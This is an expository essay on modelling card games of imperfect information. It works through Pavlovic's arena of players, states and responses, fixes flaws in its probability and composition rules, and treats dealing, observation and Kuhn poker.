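# Modelling Games of Imperfect Information with Private Positions and Public Payoffs

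## Hidden positions and known preferences

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's gain depends on the others' choices as well as his own. Card games have served as examples since the field began. A poker player knows the rules, the size of the pot and the opponent's aim, which is to win it, but he is uncertain about the opponent's position because he cannot see the opponent's cards.

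In haggling, preferences are hidden instead of positions. A buyer in a carpet shop can see the carpet and has heard every offer so far, but he does not know the lowest price the seller would accept. In his University of Amsterdam lecture course *Game Theory 2024*, Endriss (2024) uses haggling as the example of *incomplete information*, meaning uncertainty about the rules of the game, which include what the other players stand to gain. His example of *imperfect information*, meaning uncertainty about the current state of play, is Battleship, the board game in which each player hides a fleet on a grid.

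In *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic draws the same distinction in terms of secrets and types. Every player has some secrets, which determine the player's state, and a type, which determines preferences and behaviour. In poker, the cards are the secrets, while risk aversion and playing habits belong to the type. Under imperfect information, the types are public and the secrets private. Pavlovic also applies the distinction to cryptography, where the algorithm is the system's type and the keys are its secrets, and to door locks: "The key is the secret, the lock is the type." A burglar who has studied the lock but lacks the key faces imperfect information. With a child-proof lock, which usually has no key, the type is hidden, and the lock works only until the toddler understands the mechanism.

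Pavlovic's purpose was to argue that security is a game of incomplete information. Cryptographers, following Auguste Kerckhoffs, hold that a system should stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the keys, which makes code-breaking a game of imperfect information. Pavlovic replies that defenders gain by studying the attacker's methods and obscuring their own. The model with private positions and public payoffs, which is the part of his paper useful for card games, takes up one short passage in the appendix as a step toward that argument.

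Players can know the stakes without knowing each other's preferences. The economist John Harsanyi (1967) remarks in a footnote to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* that two players may both know how much money each outcome pays and still not know how much risk the other would run to win more. A model with public payoffs assumes this difficulty away, most simply by counting a dollar as one unit of gain for everybody. Treating poker as a game of imperfect information is therefore a modeller's decision, and a reasonable one when the stakes are small or the players experienced. Endriss asks his students which kind of information poker involves, and notes that the researchers who built strong programs for two-player poker modelled it as a game of imperfect information.

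### Moves, payoffs and equilibrium

The basic vocabulary fits into a game with two coins. In Matching Pennies, players A and B each lay down a penny, heads or tails up. If the faces match, A takes both coins; if they differ, B does. Laying the coin heads up is a *move*, an action a player can take, and so is laying it tails up. A *payoff matrix* lists the gains for every combination of moves, here with A's gain first in each cell:

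| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **A plays tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A *strategy* is a rule that gives a player's choice, possibly a random one, wherever the player may have to choose. Each player chooses only once here, so a strategy comes down to a single number, the probability of heads. Call it *p* for A and *q* for B. Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives A an average gain of

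(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1),

and B the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose A favours heads and plays it six times in ten. B can then play tails every time and win a fifth of a penny per round on average. If A plays heads exactly half the time, the first factor is zero and nothing B does makes any difference.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only his own. *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, a paper on experiments with such games, writes the condition for two players as a pair of inequalities: the pair (*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) is an equilibrium if

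*U*₁(*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) ≥ *U*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂\*) for every strategy *s*₁ of the first player,

*U*₂(*s*₁\*, *s*₂\*) ≥ *U*₂(*s*₁\*, *s*₂) for every strategy *s*₂ of the second,

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the players' gains. None of the four cells of the table passes this test, since in each of them the loser would rather have turned his coin over. Random strategies do better. If B plays heads more than half the time, A's best reply is always heads, to which B's best reply is always tails, so B's original strategy cannot belong to an equilibrium. The same reasoning rules out every other lopsided strategy and leaves only *p* = *q* = ½, with an average gain of zero for both. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once players may randomise. An equilibrium strategy need not be the most profitable one against a weak opponent: at *p* = ½ player A is safe, but she also earns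 nothing from an opponent who always plays heads.

B expects A to mix evenly because B knows what A wants and supposes that A knows what B wants, so this reasoning requires more than each player knowing the table. A fact is *common knowledge* when all players know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. Harsanyi points out that if the payoffs are not common knowledge, A must form an expectation about B's payoffs, then another about B's expectation of A's payoffs, then a third about B's second-order expectation, in an endless series. Public payoff matrices stop this series for preferences, so "public" has to mean common knowledge.

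### What a matrix leaves out

Suppose A lays her penny first and puts a cup over it before B chooses. If the cup is opaque, B is no better off than before, so the equilibrium is still an even mix and A's expected gain is zero. If the cup is made of glass, B sees the penny, plays the other face and wins a penny every time. The 2×2 table above describes both games equally well, because the moves and the payoffs are the same. *ECE-GY 6263 Game Theory* (Zhu and Pan, 2019), a set of notes from a graduate course, starts from the same game to explain why a matrix does not carry all the information needed.

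A larger table can correct the numbers. With the glass cup, B has four plans: always heads, always tails, copy A, or do the opposite of A. A table with two rows and four columns shows that the last plan always wins. But each column is a whole plan, drawn up before play, so the moment when B sees the coin is only implicit in the plans' definitions.

The *extensive form* preserves that moment by describing a game as a tree. Play starts at the root. Each branching point, or node, belongs to one player, each branch leaving it is a move, and each path ends in a list of payoffs. For Matching Pennies with a cup, the root belongs to A and has two branches, each leading to a node where B has two moves. B knows which of his nodes he is at if the cup is glass, but not if it is opaque. The modeller represents the opaque cup by grouping B's two nodes into an *information set*, a set of nodes that the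 player to move cannot tell apart. B's strategy must then prescribe the same behaviour at both. Endriss accordingly describes a game of imperfect information as an ordinary tree in which certain strategies are forbidden. He also requires all nodes in an information set to belong to the same player and offer the same moves, because otherwise the player could work out where he was from the moves available.

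Card games also need *chance moves*, because no player chooses the hands. A chance move is a random event treated as the move of an extra player, often called Nature, who follows fixed probabilities. Endriss's simplified poker has three cards, a king, a queen and a jack. Two players put in a dollar each and draw one card each. The first player bets another dollar or folds. After a bet, the second player calls by adding a dollar or folds. A player who folds loses his first dollar. If the second player calls, the player with the higher card wins two dollars from the other. Nature moves first and picks one of six deals, each with probability ⅙. The first player then has six nodes but only three information sets, one for each card he may hold. When he holds the queen, for example, he cannot tell whether his opponent has the king or the jack. The second player's six nodes after a bet also form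 three information sets of two nodes each. Each player has two choices at each of three information sets and therefore eight plans without randomisation, so the game also fits into an 8×8 table of gains averaged over the six deals, though the table does not show that the players held private cards.

The two examples also show how two descriptions of hidden information are related. Textbooks tend to speak of hidden moves. *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, gives the traditional definition of imperfect information as uncertainty about previous actions. Pavlovic speaks of hidden positions. A position is the result of earlier moves. The coin is under the cup because A put it there, the ships in Battleship are where the opponent placed them, and a player holds the queen because of a chance move. A player who cannot see a move cannot see the resulting position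 either.

Private positions still describe some things better than information sets do. Information sets, as usually drawn, cover only what the player about to move knows. The game theorists Battigalli and Bonanno object that, for reasons like this, the language of extensive games cannot settle some simple questions, such as whether every player knows that play has reached a certain part of the tree. A player has a private position at all times, so a player holding the queen still knows it during the opponent's turn.

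### Where the ideas come from

The French mathematician Émile Borel gave poker a chapter in a 1938 book, as Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* recounts, and John von Neumann worked out a similar model. It appeared in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which he wrote with the economist Oskar Morgenstern and whose publication most game theorists regard as the start of their field. The book also distinguishes between the two kinds of ignorance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern write that their theory assumes complete information throughout. In a footnote they make one exception, for games whose rules prescribe that certain participants lack certain pieces of information, and they write that this kind of ignorance is "rather to be called" imperfect information. They rejected all other kinds as vaguely defined, and doubted that incomplete information mattered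 as much as economists supposed.

Harold Kuhn, a mathematician at Princeton, gave the game tree with information sets its standard form in a 1953 paper. In 1950 he had published a three-card poker game with somewhat more complex betting than Endriss's. Notes from MIT still use Kuhn's game as their running example of a game tree.

In three papers of 1967 and 1968, Harsanyi took up games of incomplete information, which the 1944 book had set aside. He called the near-total restriction to complete information "a major analytical deficiency", since parties to real economic and military conflicts often do not know each other's payoffs. He distinguished complete information, which concerns the rules of the game, from perfect information, which concerns earlier moves, including chance moves. He then turned ignorance of the rules into ignorance of an earlier move by letting an unseen chance move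 select the players' characteristics before play begins.

Hidden positions as such came from computer science. Reif (1979), in *Universal games of incomplete information*, studied two-player games in which parts of each position are visible to only one player, and asked how hard it is to determine who wins. For the hardest of these games, the time required grows doubly exponentially with the size of the position. Reif (1984), in *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information*, extended the analysis and gave nearly optimal decision procedures. Pavlovic cites neither Kuhn nor Reif. He came to private positions through the study of security and placed them beside the payoff matrices in what he calls an "arena", a set of players with the responses they may make to each other.

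Reif's titles can mislead, because he uses "incomplete information" for a hidden part of the position, which Harsanyi and Pavlovic call imperfect information. The looser usage persists among computer scientists. In *Games with Missing Information*, a lecture at Dresden, Strass (2026) describes a player's ignorance of the opponents' cards as a form of "incomplete knowledge". Li, Zanuttini and Ventos stay closer to Harsanyi's sense in *Combinatorial Games with Incomplete Information*, where they say that the players of such games lack common knowledge of the game they play. Pavlovic uses the term in two ways. In the body of his paper it means that types and secrets are both unknown, but in his appendix he describes a contest over territory as a game of "perfect but incomplete information", in which the players see each other's positions and have to learn each other's plans. The second usage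 is better, because it lets the two kinds of ignorance vary independently. With any of these authors, it is safer to check what the players cannot see than to rely on the term.

### The modelling task

Pavlovic models a card game by treating A's hand as an element of one set and B's hand as an element of another. Neither player sees the other's hand, and each response updates the responding player's position. Both players can see the payoff matrices, which usually do not change. Modelling an actual game requires more detail, because Pavlovic does not specify where the first hands come from or with what probabilities, or how much of a move the opponent observes when, for example, a player discards a card face down.

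In the three-card game, a bet followed by a call wins the first player two dollars if he holds the king and costs him two if he holds the jack. A matrix whose rows and columns list only moves cannot show this difference. "Public payoffs" must therefore mean that both players know what every combination of moves would pay under every deal, even though a player cannot work out his gain from the moves alone.

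The model still needs these missing rules, which should keep private positions separate from public preferences. The completed model should determine a game tree, or an equivalent description of who observes what, from which one can calculate what a player should believe about the opponent's hand and which strategies form an equilibrium. It should also make clear when a player is no longer just unsure of the opponent's cards but of the opponent's aims, because the payoff matrices are then no longer public and the model does not apply without changes.

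## The arena: players, states and responses

In Pavlovic's model, a player A is a pair of sets ⟨M_A, S_A⟩, where M_A contains the moves available to A and S_A contains the states that A may observe. In Matching Pennies, M_A and M_B both consist of heads and tails. The definition does not separately specify a starting state, payoffs, or which moves are legal in which state, so a modeller has to build these into the states or the responses.

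A *simple response* of player B to player A, in symbols Σ : A → B, is a table of zeros and ones with four arguments:

Σ : M_A × S_B × S_B × M_B → {0, 1}.

The arguments are A's move a, B's current state β, B's next state β′ and B's own move b. If the entry Σ(a, β, β′, b) is 1, then B, on seeing the move a in state β, may answer with b and pass into state β′. The shorthand for this is

⟨a, β⟩ → ⟨β′, b⟩.

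In Matching Pennies with a glass cup, B's winning response consists of ⟨heads, β⟩ → ⟨β, tails⟩ and ⟨tails, β⟩ → ⟨β, heads⟩. A simple response may permit several answers to the same move, or none. The model hides A's position by leaving A's state out of the four arguments, so B can base his answer on A's move but not on A's state.

A *mixed response* Φ : A → B has the same four arguments, but its entries are probabilities. An arena consists of the players and a set of such responses.

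Responses can be chained. If B responds to A and C responds to B, then C has a derived response to A, with B as the "man in the middle":

from ⟨a, β⟩ → ⟨β′, b⟩ and ⟨b, γ⟩ → ⟨γ′, c⟩, conclude ⟨a, γ⟩ → ⟨γ′, c⟩.

For mixed responses, the composite entry (Φ;Ψ)(a, γ, γ′, c) is the sum of Φ(a, β, β′, b) · Ψ(b, γ, γ′, c) over all β, β′ and b. C may be the same player as A, and the chain then runs from one of A's moves through B's answer to A's next move.

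### Games without hidden positions

When nothing is hidden, both players' states are pairs of payoff matrices:

S_A = S_B = (ℝ × ℝ)^(M_A × M_B).

The exponent denotes a set of functions, each of which assigns two real numbers, A's gain and B's gain, to every pair of moves. A state of Matching Pennies therefore consists of the eight numbers in its payoff table. Pavlovic acknowledges that "state" is an odd name for something that normally doesn't change during play. Treating the payoffs as a state lets a single response cover every game with the same moves, because the response takes the payoffs as an input. States that change are useful when, for example, later rounds are worth less than earlier ones.

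B's best response permits exactly those answers that maximise his gain. If σ is the pair of payoff matrices and σ_B is B's own matrix, then

⟨a, σ⟩ → ⟨σ, b⟩ if and only if σ_B(a, y) ≤ σ_B(a, b) for every y in M_B.

A's best response follows the same rule. Equilibria are supposed to be the fixed points of the composed best responses, meaning the moves that the composition maps to themselves.

*A semantical approach to equilibria and rationality* (Pavlovic, 2009) uses the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In its version, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 11 and the other gets 0. Defection is the best response to either move, so A's defection leads to B's defection, which leads back to A's, and mutual defection is an equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, A's heads leads to B's tails, which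 leads to A's tails. A's tails then leads to B's heads, which leads to A's heads. Neither of A's moves leads straight back to itself through B's response, as expected, since the game has no equilibrium without randomisation.

### Private positions and a trick game

For games of imperfect information, Pavlovic adds a set of private positions for each player, P_A and P_B:

S_A = P_A × (ℝ × ℝ)^(M_A × M_B)

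S_B = P_B × (ℝ × ℝ)^(M_A × M_B).

A's state now has two parts, her private position and the pair of payoff matrices. Each player stores a copy of the matrices, and the equations allow these copies to differ. Public payoffs therefore require the extra condition that the copies are the same and that this is common knowledge.

A small trick-taking game shows how the parts fit together. The deck has five cards, numbered 1 to 5. A and B hold two cards each, and the fifth card stays face down. A leads a card, B answers with either of his, and the higher card wins the trick. A then leads her other card and B plays his last. The loser of each trick gives the winner one point.

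Both M_A and M_B are the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. A private position is the set of cards still in the player's hand, so each player has sixteen: ten hands of two cards, five of one card, and the empty hand ∅. Playing a card removes it from the hand. Suppose A holds {2, 4}, B holds {1, 5} and the 3 is face down. One way to play the game is as follows:

| Event | A's hand | B's hand | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
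| Deal | {2, 4} | {1, 5} | |
| A leads the 4 | {2} | {1, 5} | |
| B answers with the 5 | {2} | {1} | −1 |
| A leads the 2 | ∅ | {1} | |
| B answers with the 1 | ∅ | ∅ | +1 |

If we leave out the payoff matrices, which stay the same, B's two answers are ⟨4, {1, 5}⟩ → ⟨{1}, 5⟩ and ⟨2, {1}⟩ → ⟨∅, 1⟩. A's total is zero, as it would be in any order of play with this deal, because B's 5 beats both of A's cards and B's 1 loses to both.

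A single public matrix scores every trick. These are A's gains, and B's are the same with the opposite sign:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 | B plays 4 | B plays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **A plays 2** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **A plays 3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **A plays 4** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **A plays 5** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

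The zeros on the diagonal are placeholders, because the deck has only one card of each number. The matrix works for every deal because the winner of a trick depends only on the moves, which both players can see. In the three-card poker game, the winner of a called bet depends on the players' private cards.

The matrix does not show which cards a player may play. M_B contains all five cards whatever B holds, and the best-response formula compares all of them, so it selects the 5 as B's answer to a 4 even if his hand is {1, 3}. The modeller has to write legality into the response. An entry ⟨a, h⟩ → ⟨h′, b⟩ may equal 1 only if the card b is in the hand h and the new hand h′ is h without b. Without the condition on h′, B could play the 5 and keep it. The definition of a response does not rule out either kind of illegal play, but an arena comes with a chosen set of responses, and the modeller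 can restrict that set to legal ones.

Even a legal best response maximizes only the payoff from the current trick. Suppose B holds {3, 5} instead, and A leads the 2 from {2, 4}. Both of B's cards win, and they have equal payoffs in the matrix. But if B plays the 3, his remaining 5 will beat A's 4 on the next trick, and if he plays the 5, his remaining 3 will lose. The players care about the sum over both tricks, which no single entry of the matrix contains.

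A's opening lead poses another difficulty because a response needs an earlier move by B, and B has not moved yet. One remedy is to add a dummy move, "start", to M_B and write the lead as ⟨start, {2, 4}⟩ → ⟨{2}, 4⟩. Her second lead is an ordinary response to B's card, ⟨5, {2}⟩ → ⟨∅, 2⟩. Without some such convention, two players who only respond may wait for each other indefinitely. Hedges (2019), in *The game semantics of game theory*, works through a version of Matching Pennies that can deadlock in this way because each player can make his choice depend on the other's.

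### What the probabilities add up to

Suppose B holds {1, 5} and tosses a coin to choose his card. Whatever A leads, the natural entries are ½ for playing the 1 and keeping {5}, and ½ for playing the 5 and keeping {1}. With one card left, he plays it with probability 1. Pavlovic describes mixed responses this way in prose, saying that B has a certain probability of answering a with b at state β. The entries for each state should then add up to 1.

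The formula in the definition requires something else. For every move a,

the sum of Φ(a, β, β′, b) over β, β′ and b is 1.

This sum runs over B's current state as well as his next state and his move. Starting from {1, 5}, B can have cards to play in three positions: {1, 5}, {1} and {5}. The coin-tossing response gives each position a total of 1, so the sum is 3. Dividing every entry by three would satisfy the formula, and the entry for playing the 5 from {1, 5} would fall from ½ to ⅙. That ⅙ is the probability that B holds {1, 5} and plays the 5, if all three positions are equally likely, and not the probability that he plays the 5 when he holds {1, 5}. The table would then combine B's strategy with a guess about his hand, even though he can see it. The formula does not determine this guess, and any position with probability zero under the guess would have no strategy.

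The definition also requires that, for each move a, only finitely many entries be nonzero. There are infinitely many payoff matrices, each belonging to a different state, so a mixed response can cover only finitely many of them. Unlike the best response, a single mixed response therefore cannot serve a whole family of games. The requirement is probably not a misprint, because Pavlovic gives the same formula in both the preprint and the published workshop version.

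To match the prose, the sum over β′ and b alone must be 1 for every move a *and every state β*, with finitely many non-zero entries in each sum. The 2009 paper in effect used this convention, since Pavlovic defines a random process there by one probability distribution for each combination of input and state. In the trick game, the empty hand still needs separate treatment because B has no card to play. The modeller can add a "pass" move or end the game there.

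### What composition forgets

The composition rule has a related fault. The middle player's states β and β′ appear in its premises but not in its conclusion. Over several rounds this erases the player's memory. With A holding {2, 4} and B holding {1, 5}, compose B's response with A's and then with B's again, so that the chain runs from A's first lead to B's second answer:

⟨4, {1, 5}⟩ → ⟨{1}, 5⟩

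⟨5, {2}⟩ → ⟨∅, 2⟩

⟨2, {1, 5}⟩ → ⟨{1}, 5⟩

Each line is a legal response on its own. The rule allows the chain because it only requires the moves to match, and doesn't require B to start his second response in the state where his first one ended. B therefore wins both tricks with the same 5 and still holds the 1 at the end. A loses two points on a deal where her total must be zero.

The coin-tossing response has the same problem. After division by three, B plays the 1 or the 5 with probability ½ each time, and his second answer is independent of his first, so the sequences 1–1, 1–5, 5–1 and 5–5 each have probability ¼. A's total is +2 in a quarter of the games, −2 in another quarter and 0 in the rest. The average is correct, but summing over B's states in effect deals him a new hand before every answer, so half of these games could not have happened.

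Correcting only the normalisation makes things worse, because the two original formulas are at least consistent with each other. Composing two tables that each add up to 1 gives a table that also adds up to 1. If each of B's states has its own distribution but the composition rule is unchanged, the composite's entries for a given move and a given state of the final player add up to the number of B's states, which is 3 here.

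Composition is associative, as Pavlovic remarks, because the order of summation makes no difference. Pavlovic also says that it has a unit, meaning a response that leaves any other unchanged when composed with it, but this fails when the responding player has more than one state. For example, two responses can differ only in whether B, after playing the 5 from {1, 5}, gives it up or keeps it. Composing either with a further response from B to B gives the same result, since only B's moves survive, so no unit can return both unchanged.

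The claim about equilibria also fails if one applies the rule literally. Without hidden positions, B's state is the pair of payoff matrices, and composition ranges over all possible pairs. In Matching Pennies, A's heads can then lead to B's heads, because B wants the pennies to match in some of his possible states. B's heads leads to A's heads, which wrongly makes heads a fixed point. The earlier calculation for this game was correct only because it held the payoffs fixed.

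Even with fixed payoffs, we need to track B's answer. If two friends gain only by choosing the same café, either café is a fixed point for each of them, but choosing different cafés is not an equilibrium.

### Keeping the state

A *Mealy machine*, a standard device in computer science, avoids these faults. It takes an input, moves to a new state and produces an output. A response is a Mealy machine whose input is the opponent's move and whose output is the player's own move. *Effectful Mealy Machines* (Bonchi, Di Lavore and Román, 2024) develops a general theory of how these machines combine. In this theory, a probabilistic machine has one distribution over next states and outputs for each state and input. When one machine's output becomes another's input, the combined machine stores the states of both. Each machine also has an initial state, which the deal sets in a card game.

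In the arena's notation, the repaired composite is

(Φ;Ψ)(a, (β, γ), (β′, γ′), c) = the sum of Φ(a, β, β′, b) · Ψ(b, γ, γ′, c) over b.

Only the intermediate move b disappears. For each move a and each pair of states (β, γ), the entries sum to 1 if those of Φ and Ψ do for each of their own states. The unit is a single-state machine that passes its input on unchanged. Associativity needs care because grouping three machines differently gives differently bracketed sets of states. Bonchi and colleagues set up their definition so that the bracketing makes no difference. The composite is not a response by C alone, because its state includes B's private position. The modeller can calculate with this state, but neither B nor C sees all of it.

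For the second trick, the modeller has to run the same machine again rather than attach a copy, because a copy would have its own store of cards and B could play the 5 twice. Here the machine consists of B's response followed by A's. After A has led the 4, the stored hands are {1, 5} for B and {2} for A. If B answers the 4 with the 5, A then plays the 2, and the stored hands become {1} for B and ∅ for A. The 2 is the next input, and B can answer only with the 1. If B tosses a coin for his first card, he plays 1–5 or 5–1, each with probability ½, and A's total is zero in both cases.

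The equilibrium calculation works in the same way. The modeller keeps both players' states, requires the two copies of the payoff matrices to agree, and records B's response along with A's move. If each move is a best response to the other, the pair is an equilibrium without randomisation.

### The game as a process

In the 2009 paper, Pavlovic separates the game from the players. A game is there a process

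ϱ : A × X → B × X,

in which the letters have new meanings: A stands for the moves of all players taken together, B for their payoffs and X for their positions. From everyone's moves and the joint position, ϱ gives each player a payoff and produces a new joint position. A player's response takes the other players' moves and the part of the position visible to that player, and gives only a move.

For the trick game, ϱ takes the two cards and the two hands, awards the point and removes the cards from the hands. The removal rule then appears once, in the game, instead of in every response, and no player can keep a card he has played. The modeller can also enforce legality by having ϱ give no result when a player does not hold the card he plays. Payoffs may depend on positions as well as moves, as poker requires. But the order of play is less clear than in the arena. Each player's response takes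 the other's card as an input, so a single step of ϱ per trick does not show that A plays first. Treating each card as a separate step, with the card on the table as part of the position, restores the order.

Positions can also serve as memory. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the position may be the list of all earlier rounds or just the last one. The last round is enough for tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's previous move and was among the most successful strategies in tournaments reported by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever or defect forever if their first moves agree. Otherwise, each alternates between cooperating and defecting. In another of Pavlovic's examples, the position records each player's accumulated winnings, which lose half their value every round. Each player's holdings approach $20 if both always cooperate and $2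 if both always defect. The $11 advantage from defecting once shrinks to about a cent after ten more rounds.

An equilibrium in this version is a fixed point of all the responses together, so every player's move must be a response to the same combination of moves, and the two friends cannot end up in different cafés. For random play, Pavlovic proposes that players choose each move with a probability proportional to its payoff, and calls the resulting long-run distribution a "stochastic Nash equilibrium". It need not be an equilibrium in the usual sense. In one variant of Matching Pennies, A gets 3 for two heads, 1 for two tails and nothing otherwise, while B gets 1 if the faces differ and nothing if they match. Only one response to each move has a positive payoff, so each player chooses it with certainty. Play then cycles through all four combinations, and both players show heads half the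 time. But if B shows heads half the time, A gets 1½ on average from heads and only ½ from tails, so she should always play heads. In the true equilibrium, B plays heads only a quarter of the time, which makes A indifferent between heads and tails.

In *Compositional Game Theory*, Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016) name the 2009 version as one of the two main predecessors of their *open games*, components from which one can assemble a larger game together with its equilibria. Hedges calls the 2009 version perhaps the closest relative of his own approach.

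### Other meanings of "arena"

Elsewhere in computer science, an arena is usually the graph on which a game takes place, as *One-to-Two-Player Lifting for Mildly Growing Memory* (2021) states. In *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025), each point of the graph belongs to one of two players, Adam or Eve, and whoever owns the point where a token lies moves it along an edge. *Doomsday Equilibria for Omega-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2013) defines a "game arena" for any number of players by dividing the states among them and adding an initial state, a set of actions and a transition function. In *Rabin Games Revisited* (2026), both players choose an action at every state, one after the other, and a game is an arena together with a winning condition.

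An arena in this sense contains the rules of movement but no strategies or aims. Pavlovic's arena contains strategies as responses and aims as payoff matrices inside the states, but its only rules of movement are those the modeller writes into the responses. If the trick game were modelled as a graph, it would need no separate legality condition, because there would be no edge for playing the 5 from a hand that lacks it.

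"Arena" has two other meanings in neighbouring fields. In game semantics, which uses games to give meaning to computer programs, *Estimation of the length of interactions in arena game semantics* (2011) defines an arena as consisting of moves, a label assigning each move to the program or its environment, and a relation specifying which moves enable which others. In *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency*, Capucci, Ghani and colleagues (2021) use the word for the part of an open game that turns strategies into moves and passes payoffs back. They keep the rule that selects equilibria separate because most ways of combining arenas do not extend correctly to that rule. Pavlovic also uses "arena" less formally in the body of his paper, as a heading for the description of the territories, borders and forces in his game of attack and defence.

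## Completing the rules: the deal, the view and the payoffs

Once each response keeps its state, an arena can track a hand of cards from one move to the next. The modeller still has to specify who begins, where the cards come from, how much the players see of each other's moves and, in poker, how the winner is decided, preferably in that order, because the later choices depend on the earlier ones. For example, the cards a player may play depend on the hand, which depends on the deal.

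### The start and the deal

In a card game, chance moves first. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) begins every game in a state where no player acts. Chance then selects the first real situation, and a separate rule specifies which players act in each later state. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), the state instead records whose turn it is, and everybody else makes an empty move. Either way, A leads in the trick game because the situation after the deal makes it her turn, and the dummy move "start" becomes unnecessary. If the winner of each trick led the next, as in whist, the state would also have to record who won.

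The simplest way to deal in Pavlovic's notation, drawing A's hand from P_A and B's hand separately from P_B, can give both players the same card. In the trick game, each player holds two of the five cards, so separate draws give 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of hands, 70 of which share at least one card. Whatever two cards A receives, B can receive three different pairs from the remaining three cards, so there are 10 × 3 = 30 possible deals. A shuffled deck has 120 possible orders, and each deal comes from four of them, since swapping A's two cards or B's two makes no difference. Each deal therefore has probability 4/120 = 1/30.

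The other card game, Kuhn poker, has a deck of three cards, and each player gets one. The two players can't hold the same card, so only six of the nine pairs of cards can be dealt, each with probability ⅙.

The hands are not independent, because a player's own cards carry information about the opponent's. Before A looks at her hand in the trick game, the probability that B holds the 5 is 2/5. If she finds {2, 4}, it rises to 2/3, and if she finds the 5, it falls to zero. With two separate draws it would stay at 2/5 in every case. The model therefore needs a chance move with a *joint distribution*, which assigns a probability to each pair of hands:

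μ(h_A, h_B) = 1/30 if the two hands have no card in common, and 0 otherwise.

The modeller can also deal in two steps, giving A one of ten hands with probability 1/10 each and then B one of the three that remain with probability ⅓ each. Each pair of hands still has probability 1/30, but the second step has to depend on the result of the first.

Even with a full deck, drawing the two poker hands separately would put at least one card in both hands about 41% of the time. There are 2,598,960 five-card hands, but once one player has taken five cards, the other can receive only 1,533,939 of them.

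Borel's and von Neumann's poker models nevertheless assume that the hands are independent, and represent each hand by a random number between 0 and 1. Ferguson and Ferguson point out that this assumption fails for distinct hands from a finite deck, and calculate how dependence changes Borel's game. In that game, the first player bets or folds, and the second player calls or folds after a bet. If the ante is 1, the bet is 2 and the hands are independent, the first player should bet with the best 75% of hands and the second should call with the best half. Ferguson and Ferguson then let the hands follow a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of −0.6, so when one player has a strong hand, the other tends to have a weak one. The first player should now bet with only about 60% of hands, and the second should call with about 44%. Similar correlations occur in small decks. For example,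 two cards drawn from a deck numbered 1 to 3 have a correlation of −½.

The players must also agree on the probabilities, so Kovařík and colleagues make the chance player's policy publicly known. If A suspected B of stacking the deck, she would be uncertain about the rules too, and the game would no longer involve only imperfect information.

Thielscher (2010), in *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games*, gives an example of a joint deal in a language for writing machine-readable game rules. A dealer called "random" gives one card each to two players, Jane and Rick, from a deck of eight. The dealer chooses both cards in a single move, which is legal only if the cards differ, so there are 56 deals instead of 64. The language makes all of the dealer's legal moves equally likely. A modeller who wants unequal odds can list several moves with the same effect. For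 example, the modeller can represent a coin that shows heads a third of the time with three moves, two of which produce tails.

A correct deal also limits the joint positions that can arise later. Each player in the trick game has 16 private positions, which makes 256 pairs, but only 86 can occur: 30 after the deal, 30 after A's first lead, 20 after B's answer, 5 after A's second lead and 1 at the end. The players' responses do not need to enforce this limit, because players only remove cards from their hands. In a game where players draw new cards, a draw by B would have to avoid the cards A holds, but B's response cannot depend on A's hand, so each draw must be another chance move.

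### Seeing moves and knowing which are legal

A response in Pavlovic's arena takes the opponent's move as an input, so B always learns exactly what A did. This suits the trick game, where players lay their cards face up, and Kuhn poker, where they bet aloud. In a game with face-down discards, however, B's response to the move "discard the 3" can depend on the 3, which B should not see.

The remedy is to separate the move from what the players observe of it. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, every change of state produces one public observation and a private observation for each player. For the discard, the public observation is that A discarded a card, and A's private observation is that it was the 3. Thielscher's language has the opposite default to Pavlovic's, in that players see nothing of each other's moves unless the modeller adds a rule with the keyword "sees". Without the two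 rules that show each player the other's moves, chess becomes Kriegspiel, a variant in which the players have to guess where the opposing pieces are.

Players may not see their own payoffs. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a wallet and does not look inside straight away. The modeller should therefore decide separately what a play is worth and when the players find out.

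Players need to know which moves are legal, either by working it out or by being told. In the trick game, a player can tell from his own hand. In Kuhn poker, both moves are legal whatever the card. Kriegspiel is harder because a bishop's path may be blocked by a piece that the bishop's player cannot see. Thielscher therefore makes every *attempt* at a move legal, and a referee checks it against the real board. After an invalid attempt, the player learns that he must try again. After a valid one, the opponent learns that it is his turn. Thielscher also recommends a rule against repeating a rejected attempt, since a player could otherwise repeat it forever.

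### Kuhn poker

The rules come from Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*. The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Players A and B each ante one unit and take one card, and the third card stays out of play. They take turns betting one unit or passing, starting with A. Two passes in a row or two bets in a row end the hand, and the player with the higher card wins what the other has put in. A pass after a bet also ends the hand, and the player who passed loses his ante. In ordinary poker terms, the second bet is a call, a pass after a bet is a fold, and any other pass is a check.

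For each deal, there are five ways to play the hand:

| A | B | A again | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | 1 with the higher card, −1 with the lower |
| pass | bet | pass | −1 |
| pass | bet | bet | 2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |
| bet | pass | | 1 |
| bet | bet | | 2 with the higher card, −2 with the lower |

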